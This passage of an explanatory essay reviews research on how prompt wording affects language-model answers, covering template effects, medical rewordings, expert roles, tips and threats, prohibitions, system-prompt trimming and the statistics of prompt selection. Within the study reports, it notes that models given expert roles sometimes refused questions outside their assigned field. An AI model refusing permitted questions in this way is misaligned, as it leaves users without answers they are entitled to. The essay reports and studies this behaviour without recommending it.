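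Sadrieh measured how much of the variation belongs to particular pairings of template and question. He fine-tuned four open models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on eleven datasets they hadn't seen in training, each with 5 to 15 templates written by people. He then compared two spreads. The global spread is the gap between the best and worst template on the whole dataset. The local spread is the gap between the best and worst template for each question, averaged over the questions. The interaction fraction is the part of the local spread that a fixed ranking of templates can't explain:

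interaction fraction = 1 − global spread / local spread

If one template were best and another worst on every question, the two spreads would be equal and the fraction would be 0%. In the ten-question example above, the global spread is 0 and the local spread is 0.6, so the fraction is 100%. Sadrieh's average fraction was 54%. It was above 70% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but only about 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every question.

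So more than half of the difference that wording made on a typical question did not come from one template being better overall. The best wording often changes from one question to the next, as well as from one model to the next. Finding the template with the highest average accuracy therefore solves less than half of the problem.

The 54% is a share of the gap between best and worst, not of the variance defined earlier, and it includes random flips on near-ties as well as systematic effects. Sadrieh also marked answers by their overlap with a reference text, a kind of marking that Hua and colleagues distrust. But when he checked outputs by hand, the models were giving answers in the right form, so format errors probably don't explain most of the result.

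His own comparison of marking methods found the opposite of theirs. When he scored the same models by the probability of each possible answer, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank. He argues that this method hides sensitivity, because the right option only has to remain more probable than the others on the list, while a deployed model has no list and must write the answer itself. Hua and colleagues found that scoring by probability exaggerated sensitivity. The bias can evidently go either way, depending on whether the template suits the scoring method.

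### Medical questions in different words

A change in a model's answer to one question matters most when someone will act on that answer. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) took 200 multiple-choice medical questions and had a model rewrite each in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations, reordering the sentence or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. They checked unusually carefully that the meaning had survived. Three language-inference models tested whether the original and reworded questions implied each other, two more models looked for clinical differences, and a doctor reviewed the results. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,761 passed.

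The researchers tested these rewordings on sixteen open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, some specially trained on medical text. On average, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed the model's answer, depending on the model and benchmark. Between 15% and 37% of questions went from right to wrong, or the reverse, under at least one rewording. Recasting the question and translating clinical language into lay language did the most damage, while changing abbreviations or switching from active to passive voice did less. Medical training made no consistent difference.

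Alkaeed and colleagues took each answer from the probabilities of the five option letters, so the objection of Hua and colleagues could apply here too. It is weaker in this case because each version reworded only the question and kept the same options, letters and closing cue "Answer:". A mismatch between template and scoring could have lowered accuracy in every version, but it is less likely to explain the differences between versions.

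A bigger reservation is that the researchers compressed the models to save memory, storing their parameters at 4-bit precision, which made most of those they rechecked less stable. One Llama model switched between right and wrong answers on 20% of the questions in one benchmark when compressed, compared with 12% at higher precision. The models were also small and answered without written reasoning, so these rates shouldn't be applied to leading commercial products.

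The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was reliable. A model could change its answer with no loss of confidence, and three models averaged 90% or 91% confidence on a benchmark where they got about 40% right. Rewording the question and asking again is probably a better test of whether an answer depends on the wording than checking the reported probability.

### Training on paraphrases

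Training a model on many phrasings of the same task reduces its sensitivity to wording less than one would hope, and Sadrieh investigated why. During training, the gradient shows for each parameter whether raising or lowering it would reduce the model's error on the current examples. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each phrasing of the same examples. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the gradients for at least two phrasings pointed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters. In a Llama model with 8 billion, where he trained only a small set of added parameters, the share was 63%.

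Ordinary training averages these gradients, so opposing ones partly cancel. The averaged gradient was about a fifth shorter than the individual gradients were on average. The conflict was strongest in the first layers, which are closest to the words of the prompt, and declined in later ones.

Paraphrases pull a model in broadly the same direction, but they disagree considerably over the details. At least two of the five phrasings disagreed on 57% of parameters, compared with the 94% expected if each phrasing pushed at random. The gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

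Sadrieh then tried to resolve the disagreement. His method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest values in each gradient, picks the direction with the greater total magnitude for each parameter, and averages only the gradients that agree with it. This roughly halved the question-level variance in the two smallest models but had no such advantage in the two larger ones. Ordinary training on mixed phrasings gave the highest accuracy in most cases but didn't reliably make answers to individual questions more consistent.

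Consistent answers can also be wrong. Sadrieh examined six especially unstable examples. With the new method, the model gave the same answer under every template in four of them, but in one of those four the answer was wrong.

### Sparse prompts and detailed prompts

Sensitivity also depends on how much the prompt leaves open. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this, with 12,000 instructions in eleven versions each, or 132,000 prompts. One model rewrote the instructions, a second answered them, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores tended to have smaller standard deviations across their versions, and this relationship accounted for 70% of the variance. The paper calls it a scaling law.

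That name is too strong. A single bad answer lowers the average and raises the standard deviation, so lower averages would tend to go with higher standard deviations whatever caused the bad answers. For example, if ten answers score 90 and the eleventh scores 35, the average falls from 90 to 85 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 16.

The study also overstates the effect of wording. Under the scoring prompt, the judge had to use the whole scale and give different scores even to answers that differed only slightly. Of the ten rewrites, four added irrelevant background or made the instruction vaguer, four changed its style or added typos, and only two were straightforward paraphrases.

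Xie and colleagues found that the instructions that gave the most consistent results tended to contain technical terms and explicit directions, so they built a program to add both to other prompts. In programming tasks, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the average rose from 77 to 83. In creative writing, the standard deviation also fell by about half, but the average dropped from 79 to 73.

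In their example, a request for a function that sorts a list becomes a request that names the QuickSort algorithm. The new version adds information by specifying the algorithm, which the original left open, so it isn't surprising that the answers are more alike. This explanation also fits the loss in creative writing, where some of the variety was valuable.

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, separated wording from information much more cleanly, and on recent models. They had GPT 5.4, its small version GPT 5.4-nano and two Qwen 3.5 models classify messages that players had written in economics experiments. One task was to tell promises from empty talk. The other two were to judge how many steps ahead a player was reasoning, in a voting game and in a set of coordination games. The researchers already had codebooks, the written instructions that human annotators had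 used. They compared a minimal prompt, with a one-line description of the categories, with the full codebook. These are GPT 5.4's rates of agreement with the human annotators:

| Task | Minimal prompt | Full codebook | Full codebook with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning, voting game | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Reasoning, coordination games | 49.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

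They then kept the content the same and changed its presentation, for instance by replacing headings and bullet points with plain paragraphs. With the minimal prompt, 12 of the 48 comparisons across all models and tasks showed a significant difference. Eight were improvements and four were losses, and half of the twelve came from the smallest model. With the full codebook, only 2 of the 48 were significant, one improvement and one loss. The researchers also paraphrased the codebook by translating it into Turkish or German and back. When the prompt contained no examples, this changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

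Adding information to the prompt therefore improved scores by more than 30 points on the two reasoning tasks, while rewording it made almost no difference. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that sensitivity to wording comes mostly from prompts that leave too much out, or from small models. They also suggest using this sensitivity to test a prompt. If harmless rewording changes the results, the prompt probably needs more information.

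This is the best available evidence that wording matters much less than it used to, but it only covers average performance. The researchers compared prompts with McNemar's test, which takes the items on which two prompts disagree and checks whether one prompt is right more often. If a rewording turned fifty right answers wrong and fifty wrong answers right, the test would find no effect. Rewording could therefore still change the answers to single questions, as it did in the Wharton experiment.

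The setting was also favourable. The codebooks defined their categories with formal theory, the messages came from games with fixed rules, and the researchers kept only messages on which two human annotators agreed. Çelebi and Penczynski acknowledge that wording may matter more with sparser codebooks or messier text.

### Other results from 2026

Other recent tests show a similar difference between averages and individual cases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines whether models put a living being ahead of an object, for example when rain falls on both an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Rewording 262 of its prompts produced no statistically reliable average shift in any of the four models.

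*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests how readily models such as Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 give way when someone challenges their position, using three phrasings of each case. The models ranked broadly the same under each phrasing, but results on whether a model would hold firm or give way in a particular case agreed only moderately across phrasings.

Open-ended tasks may be more sensitive to wording, because many answers are acceptable. *AlienBench* (2026) has models invent an alien creature and scores its structural novelty. It tried six wordings of the prompt, with ten responses per model for each new wording. Mistral Large 4's scores varied the most of the models tested, with averages ranging from 5.16 to 7.97 across wordings.

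Not all of that is wording, however. The highest-scoring prompt asked what the creature looks like and how it lives, and another that scored well said the creature had evolved on its planet. A version that began "Envision a creature found on an alien world" scored 5.27, almost the same as the original.

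## Popular prompting rules put to the test

Much popular prompting advice is a phrase or habit that people can add to any prompt. These rules are easy to test because a researcher can run the same questions with and without the addition and compare the scores. The Wharton group that compared "please" with "I order you" has since tested step-by-step prompts, offers of tips and threats, and expert roles in reports 2 to 4 of its Prompting Science series. Other researchers have studied examples, capital letters and prohibitions.

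### Ask for step-by-step reasoning

This rule came from research. According to *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues found that models did better at arithmetic and logic when the prompt encouraged them to write out intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Later researchers got much of the same effect by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. It makes sense that this works, because a model that has written down the first half of a calculation can use it in the second half.

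Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, ran a carefully controlled comparison. They tried eight prompts on ten multiple-choice benchmarks with about 4,300 questions in total. Eight of the models did no reasoning of their own before answering, and four were reasoning models. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a direct prompt that asked for the answer letter only:

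| Change to the prompt | Eight models without built-in reasoning | Four reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Invent similar questions first | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Make a plan, then answer step by step | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Think step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Think step by step as a reliability engineer | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Reason inductively, step by step | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Write a background document first | −1.09 | −2.95 |
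| Repeat the prompt | −1.15 | −0.39 |

Each of the five requests to reason added about four points on the models without built-in reasoning, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. None of the five had a measurable effect on the reasoning models. According to *Temperature-Dependent Performance*, the second Wharton report also found minimal benefit for reasoning models.

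The direct prompt allowed only a letter, so the four-point gain measures the benefit of writing down some working before answering. The gain would probably be smaller for a model that already explains its answers unasked. The researchers also tested commercial reasoning models, but only with the direct prompt. Switching on GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning raised its accuracy from 61.2% to 73.9%, about three times the largest gain from any phrase on the other models. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.1 points from the same switch.

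How answers were marked could matter more than any of this. When a model invented similar questions before answering the real one, its output contained several answers in the required format. Marking the first answer instead of the last changed that method's score by more than 30 points.

Asking a model to show its working helps, but the exact phrase seems unimportant. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies a small Llama model's reasoning on maths problems. "Explain how", "Solve carefully" and "Think" all activated it, in some cases more strongly than an explicit step-by-step prompt did. A prompt that told the model to write "First" and "Therefore" but do no calculation activated it less than the bare question did.

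### Assign an expert role

AI companies have supported the advice to begin a prompt with "You are an expert". Guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages users to give the model a role, such as maths teacher or tax expert, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

For the fourth Wharton report, Meincke and colleagues gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another. Assigning the models expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the role matched the subject. Asking them to respond like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. Models given an expert role also sometimes declined to answer questions outside their supposed field, in some cases more than 10 times in 25 attempts.

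Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that giving models an expert role made them less accurate on factual questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a brief one and 66.3% with a long description. Another model scored open-ended tasks out of ten. Roles raised the average score for extracting information from a text by 0.65 and lowered the score for coding by the same amount. On one safety benchmark, a "safety monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues used mostly small models that are now old, so the size of the loss may not carry over to current ones.

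These results make sense if a role gives the model information about how to answer rather than about the subject. "Safety monitor" calls for caution and "toddler" calls for ignorant-sounding answers, but "physicist" adds no knowledge of physics. Zheng and colleagues had already tested 162 roles in 2024, and *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes the effects they found on multiple-choice accuracy as small and hard to predict. Meincke still calls roles "immensely useful" for shaping the tone and presentation of an answer.

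### Offer a tip or make a threat

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) traces the tipping rule to a social media post suggesting that models give better responses when users offer them money. The third Wharton report tested much larger bribes. According to Ukranews' *ChatGPT is no longer afraid of your threats*, the researchers promised between $1,000 and $1 trillion, threatened to harm the chatbot or a puppy, and mentioned a mother with cancer. None of this affected the models' performance.

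In *Artificial Effort*, the economists Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested a more modest offer on 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They wanted to know whether people in online experiments could get a model to do their paid work. Each model attempted eight tasks, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and solving small sudokus, and repeated each task 20 times with each prompt. Average accuracy was 68.6% with an offer of 50 cents per correct answer, 68.1% with a statement that there was no payment, and 68.5% with a neutral prompt.

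Each of these averages covers 3,680 attempts, so an average benefit of more than about three points is hard to reconcile with them. (The paper's regression tables are less useful because several of their p-values are above 1, which is impossible.) Results for one model on one task varied much more, mostly within 10 points either way, but with 20 attempts a 10-point change is only two answers.

Belotti and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model always makes its maximum effort, because its architecture fixes the computation for each query. This can't be quite right, because a reasoning model can write more or less working. The step-by-step experiments show that a prompt can change how much working a model does, though an offer of money doesn't seem to.

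Emotional appeals do little better. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing one of six emotions before questions from six benchmarks and tested three open models on the resulting prompts. Most scores stayed close to those for the question alone. Strengthening "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made only a modest difference, and sentences written by people produced similar results to those written by a model. The effects varied more on questions about social situations, where a speaker's mood could plausibly matter.

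They also trained a small program to pick an emotion for each question, which improved results more reliably than using any one emotion throughout. This fits the evidence that the best wording differs from question to question. The method is little help to someone writing prompts by hand, because the program learned from a record of which emotions had led to right answers on thousands of questions.

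### Add examples

The advice to include examples goes back to the GPT-3 paper and had good evidence behind it, but results on recent models are mixed. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared text classification prompts containing no examples with prompts containing four. With examples, GPT-5.2's scores typically rose by 1% to 3%, and slightly more on subjective tasks such as spotting sarcasm. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters often gained more than 10%, though its score fell by about 4% on one dataset.

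On reasoning problems, adding examples to a prompt can fail to help or even lower scores. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that strong models usually did no better with eight worked examples than with none, and concluded that the models mainly learned the answer format from them. In *Absurd World* (2026), which sets reasoning problems in absurd versions of the real world, examples lowered the scores of nearly all the models. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules of the world, and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules.

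Examples seem to help most when they settle a judgement that the instructions leave open. In Çelebi and Penczynski's experiment, adding examples to the full codebook made GPT 5.4 much better at telling promises from empty talk. It hardly helped the model judge reasoning in the coordination games, where the codebook alone was apparently enough.

### Write in capitals

People put important instructions in capitals because capitals stand out to human readers. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows that capitals also increase a language model's attention to a phrase, meaning the weights that determine how much a layer draws on each earlier token. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, putting a phrase in capitals raised its share of attention by about two percentage points. When the rest of the text was in lower case, accuracy also rose by 1.85 points,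 and by up to 8.95 points in other models.

Alternating capitals and small letters drew even more attention but made answers worse, by almost 14 points in one Llama model. In the two text models that reasoned before answering, changing the case typically moved accuracy by less than half a point.

The gains are weak evidence for the popular rule, because Dillitzer and colleagues used the benchmark's answer key to decide which words to capitalise. Capitalising only the right answer in a question gives the model a hint, so the change partly adds information. They did this to isolate the effect of capitals on attention, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't do the same. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model is more likely to obey an instruction in capitals.

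### List prohibitions

When a model does something unwanted, it is natural to tell it what to avoid. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested how well this works on a small Qwen model, using 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer. One version of each prompt forbade that word, for example by asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris".

The result depended on P₀, the probability of the word when the prompt didn't forbid it. Where P₀ was below 20%, the forbidden word appeared in 5% of samples. Where it was 80% or more, the word appeared in 44%. The fitted curve has the same logistic shape as the earlier calculation for uncertain questions:

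p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

The prohibition cut the use of very likely words by roughly half, but it was far from reliable. The test was also harsh, because the model had to reply with exactly one word and the prompt had ruled out the correct one. An instruction to avoid bullet points, by contrast, leaves plenty of good answers.

Mentioning a word in order to prohibit it sometimes made it more probable. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the rule. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rebound, named after the difficulty people have in not thinking of something when told not to. It appeared immediately after the prohibition and grew when longer or related text followed. But Rana found that most failures occurred because the instruction lowered the word's probability too little.

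More capable models may apply a prohibition where the author didn't intend it, whereas small models may ignore it. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that "do not do this" has a very strong effect on the newest Claude models, and that it causes confusion when a user later asks for the forbidden thing.

### Rules that worked and then expired

Tips and threats probably never worked in any general way. The experiment reported under the headline "no longer afraid" doesn't show that they once did, though the headline implies it. Rick Battle, a machine learning engineer at Broadcom who studied such phrases on earlier models, told Germain in *Do you have to be polite to AI*, "It was 100% a crapshoot back then." The same is largely true of expert roles when the goal is factual accuracy. Step-by-step requests, examples and detailed rules did help some models, but later models needed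 them less.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, calls one case of this the "Prompting Inversion". He gave three OpenAI models school maths problems in three ways: the problem alone, the problem with a step-by-step request, and a structured prompt that combined the step-by-step request with strict rules. The rules told the model to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem and forbade outside common sense. These are the percentages of right answers:

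| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 86 | 88 | 97 | 94.00 |
| Step by step | 91 | 93 | 99 | 96.36 |
| Step by step with strict rules | 93 | 97 | 97 | 94.00 |

On GPT-4o, the structured prompt did best. On GPT-5, it did no better than giving the problem alone and worse than the simple step-by-step request. One problem said that Ben's phone was "two times older" than Suzy's, which was one year old. GPT-5 interpreted this as twice as old when given the simple request, but with the structured prompt's rules it added two years to one and got the wrong answer.

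On GPT-5, the structured prompt lost its benefit but did no harm compared with using no instructions, so "inversion" is too strong a word. The evidence from the older model, GPT-4o, is also thin, because the structured prompt beat the step-by-step request by only four problems. Even if it solved four problems that the step-by-step request missed and missed none that the other solved, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. Khan also blames the step-by-step request for an error where the model's answer was correct. The sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 grows by 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the model correctly continued it with 17, but the paper counts 18 as right.

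The GPT-5 result has its own problems. Khan lists the model as a preview version dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model he tested. He also didn't ask for a clearly stated answer when he gave the model only the problem. If the marking program found no label, it took the last number in the response, which would turn "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" into 40. Some of the apparent benefit of the step-by-step request may therefore come from making answers easier for the program to read correctly.

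Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a better example because its developers had good reason to find out which instructions it still needed. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

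One of the old instructions told Claude to "default to writing no comments" and to keep any comment to one short line. (Comments are notes that explain code to human readers.) The replacement is "Write code that reads like the surrounding code", followed by a reminder to match its comments, naming and style. The old rule was wrong for users who wanted more documentation and for complicated code that needed a long explanation. The team had accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments without the rule.

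The new version tells the model more than the old rule, which fixed one answer for every project. It gives a standard and points to where the model can find it, in the files it is already editing. The model has to be good enough to infer the local habits from those files, which is presumably why the old rule made sense for earlier models.

Other changes in the same document reversed former best practice. The team used to repeat important instructions and now states each one once. It used to put detailed guidance on reviewing code into every conversation, and now stores that guidance in separate files that Claude opens when it needs them. It also replaced examples of how to use a tool with tools whose options make their use clear, such as a to-do list whose items can be "pending", "in_progress" or "completed".

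This is a developer's report on its own product, and the document doesn't include the evaluations. "No measurable loss" also depends on how small a loss the evaluations could have detected. The cut shows that most of the text was no longer needed for coding tasks like the ones tested, but it doesn't show which deleted sentences had been harmful and which merely useless.

OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6. In a passage that Willison quotes, it reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests and cut tokens by 41–66%. This is also a company reporting on its own model, but the agreement is notable because neither company has an obvious reason to want shorter prompts except that they work and cost less.

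The advice to keep prompts short may not always hold. By Shihipar's account, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, early models needed short prompts with many examples, prompts grew as models got better at understanding long ones, and now prompts are shrinking again.

### Why false rules survive

Bloggers who call prompting tips superstition are borrowing from Skinner's 1948 experiment with pigeons. Six of his eight birds developed a clear habit, such as turning anticlockwise or swinging the head from side to side, which he thought the food had rewarded by accident.

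J. E. R. Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment with closer observation and offered a different explanation in 1971. Most of their pigeons ended up pecking as the food became due, although they hadn't been pecking when it first arrived. The habits looked more like a pigeon's ordinary behaviour around food than like chance actions that a reward had reinforced.

This criticism makes the comparison fit some prompting rules better. People don't choose offers of money, threats and flattery at random either, since they already use them to get more effort out of other people. But the explanation for false rules doesn't depend on the pigeon comparison, because chance can produce convincing evidence that a useless phrase works.

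Suppose someone tries ten prompts on 20 questions each. All ten are equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%, and their results are independent. The number of right answers for one prompt then follows a binomial distribution, with an average of 14 and a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 2. A given prompt has a 10.7% chance of getting 17 or more right. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is much higher:

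1 − (1 − 0.107)¹⁰ ≈ 68%

Let F(k) be the probability that one prompt gets k or fewer right. The average score of the best prompt is then:

Σ [1 − F(k − 1)¹⁰] for k = 1 to 20 ≈ 17.0 right answers

So the "winner" scores 85% on average, and a similar calculation gives 54% for the "loser", a gap of 31 points between prompts that don't differ. With 500 questions each, the winner would average only about 73%.

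If the same person tries the winning prompt on 20 new questions, it will average 70% again. People can easily mistake that 15-point fall for a good prompt that stopped working, and they can often blame a model update. The prompt may never have worked at all, which is a reason to doubt claims that a trick "used to work" unless someone measured it properly at the time.

The same effect can inflate the reported results of a published method. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) defends combining expert roles with step-by-step requests, using results from seven benchmarks and 20 models. It tried eight roles on GPT-4o-mini and used only the best-scoring one on the larger OpenAI models. That role's score on GPT-4o-mini is therefore probably too high, and its results on the larger models are a fairer test.

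Memory and sharing make the problem worse. If 1,000 people each try a useless phrase on five questions that the model gets right 70% of the time, about 168 (0.7⁵ × 1,000) will see five right answers out of five and have a success to post. Keeping a useless phrase also takes almost no effort, so people have little reason to check whether it works.

### The advice that holds up best

The Wharton researchers found that expert roles did little for accuracy, so they suggest paying attention to how people frame a task, what material they give the model and how they check the results, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The codebook experiment supports the first two suggestions.

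Anthropic recommends much the same to users of Claude Code. A project's standing instructions should leave out what the model can see in the files and concentrate on surprises, such as a rule that all definitions of a certain kind belong in one file. A detailed set of tests can serve as a specification. A mock-up of a web page in code generally works better than a description or a screenshot.

Nearly all of this changes the information a model gets. The clearest exception is asking for step-by-step reasoning, which adds no information about the task but still helps models that don't already reason on their own. Deleting repeated instructions is another exception, since it removes words but no information.

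Adding information helps only if the information is right, and general instructions often aren't. Cat Wu, who also works on Claude Code, told Willison that her team had found statements in the old prompt that were true 90% of the time and misled the model in the other 10%. One told Claude to always verify changes to a program's user interface, which wastes time if the user only wants a word corrected. Wu advises asking how a well-intentioned person might misread each instruction, and softening it until it is true in every case. The team's new version asks Claude to run the program after larger changes, but Wu wasn't satisfied with that either, because it was unclear what counts as a large change.

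## Choosing prompts by measurement, by hand and by machine

False rules about prompting persist because a few lucky results look like evidence. The obvious remedy is to test prompts properly, and the programmer who coined the term "blind prompting" published a procedure for this in 2023. Researchers have since automated most of its steps, and in October 2026 one group reported training a small model to write the prompts too.

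### Hashimoto's procedure

The first step is to narrow the task until a program can mark the answers. Hashimoto's imaginary calendar program will eventually need the name, time, place and guests of each event, but he starts with the date alone. He accepts "next Tuesday" unchanged, because ordinary software converts such phrases into calendar dates very accurately. He also ignores capitals, stray spaces and full stops when he compares answers, so no prompt loses marks for formatting.

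Next he builds an evaluation set, a fixed collection of test cases with a scoring rule. Each case pairs an input, such as "CorpConf on 11/4", with the answer he wants, "11/4". His post uses three cases, but he recommends at least a dozen for real work.

He then scores his candidate prompts on every case, first without examples and then with some, and puts the results in a table. He doesn't always choose the most accurate prompt. If examples add four points of accuracy but triple the number of tokens, he might leave them out.

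After release, the program can ask users whether an event is correct, or record which events they change by hand. Hashimoto adds the failures to the evaluation set and uses them to develop better prompts. These cases from users are the first that weren't used to choose the prompt. A more cautious tester would set some cases aside before release and run only the chosen prompt on them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends this even though prompting doesn't train the model, because a prompt's score is biased upwards if it comes from the same cases used to choose that prompt.

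### How many cases a comparison needs

A dozen cases can expose a hopeless prompt but can't separate two decent ones. Suppose two prompts have true accuracies p₁ and p₂, and each faces its own random sample of questions. The number of questions each prompt needs is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.842, where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a prompt that scores 70% from one that scores 73% takes roughly 3,600 questions per prompt. Twelve questions per prompt are enough only for a gap as wide as 25% against 75%.

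Running both prompts on the same questions usually reduces the number, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. If D is the share of questions that exactly one of the two prompts gets right, the formula becomes:

n = 7.85 × D / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting the same three-point difference takes about 870 questions if D is 10% and about 1,740 if D is 20%. If the two prompts succeeded and failed independently, D would be about 41% and the reduction in questions would disappear.

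*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gives a real example of both problems, from a task of judging whether evidence supported claims. Two prompts tied on the development questions, each getting 16 of 24 right. On 120 fresh questions, one prompt got every question right that the other did, plus ten more, a difference of 8.34 percentage points. If the two were equally good, a split of ten to nil would happen only about once in 500 comparisons.

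Choosing the best of many candidates creates a second problem because the winner's score is partly luck, as the earlier example of ten equally good prompts showed. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) looked for it in MIPROv2, a program that searches for good instructions and examples. When MIPROv2 compared its candidates on only 16 questions, six to nine candidates tied for first place and it kept the earliest. On one task, using more questions to choose among the same proposed instructions raised the improvement on fresh cases from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

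Part of the gain from choosing a prompt by its score usually carries over to new questions. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tested an optimiser on five benchmarks and found an average improvement of 7.9 points on the questions used for selection and 5.2 on new ones. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an agent that writes research reports. A prompt chosen on 24 tasks raised the agent's score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24.

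Prompts need more test cases than ordinary code does. In *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary programs tend to work on either nearly every case or almost none, so a few passing tests are often enough to tell which. Prompts have a wider spread of success rates, and many are nearly correct. For example, if a prompt's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% before testing, the expected rate after five passes out of five is still only 6/7, or about 86%.

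### Testing without being able to predict

Critics could fairly call this procedure guess-and-check with better record-keeping. The most ambitious defence of prompting against this kind of charge is *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, by the University of Chicago computer scientists Holtzman and Tan (2025). They argue that we should treat a language model as a new kind of complex, opaque organism that people trained rather than programmed, which would make prompting a behavioural science. They write that if we met an intelligent alien species, we would learn things from playing card games with it that dissection would not easily reveal.

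They define prompt engineering as the search for the best prompt for one model, task and dataset, often by brute force and without trying to understand the result. Prompt science, in contrast, means using prompts to discover regularities in a model's behaviour and making claims that could turn out false. One of their examples comes from McCoy and colleagues, who asked models to use ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The models could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places, which are common on the internet, but did far worse with others. This result is evidence about how the models acquired the ability, and anyone can check it on another model.

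Holtzman and Tan concede that sensitivity to wording makes prompt engineering harder, but argue that it also gives scientists more to work with, because it shows which features of a text influence the model. They answer the worry that findings won't carry over between models by saying that worked examples and step-by-step reasoning have done so across many families of large models. Their example of a testable claim is that "let's think step by step" improves mathematics scores. The tests on reasoning models described earlier have since found an important exception, and scientific claims should be refined in this way.

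Their reply to the charge of "prompt hacking" is weaker. Critics say a researcher can try prompts until one gives a flattering score. Holtzman and Tan answer that a model only gives answers in combination with a prompt, so better results from a better prompt show a capability of the combination. This is right about real improvements, but it doesn't address the winner's curse.

A larger problem is that their defence covers researchers better than practitioners. Someone who scores ten prompts for a calendar and keeps the best makes no general claim, so by their definitions that person is doing engineering, not science. They compare prompting to plant breeding, which produced better crops long before anyone understood genes. But breeders could predict a little, because they knew that offspring tend to resemble their parents. Prompts don't always behave this way. In *Large Language Models as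 Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested three instructions on school maths problems with PaLM 2-L, a Google model without instruction tuning. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. A cross between them, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", scored 49.4%.

Some effects of a prompt can be predicted. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) used measurable features of a prompt's language to predict its performance on tasks in requirements engineering, the part of software development that deals with what a system must do. The best method explained only about 40% of the variance in performance, but that is still useful for discarding bad candidates. *Predictive Prompt Analysis* (2025) describes a tool that uses a model's internal features to estimate which sentence structures a prompt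 will produce. Its best predictions had an average correlation of 0.918 with the actual output, but the tool predicts grammar, not whether an answer is right.

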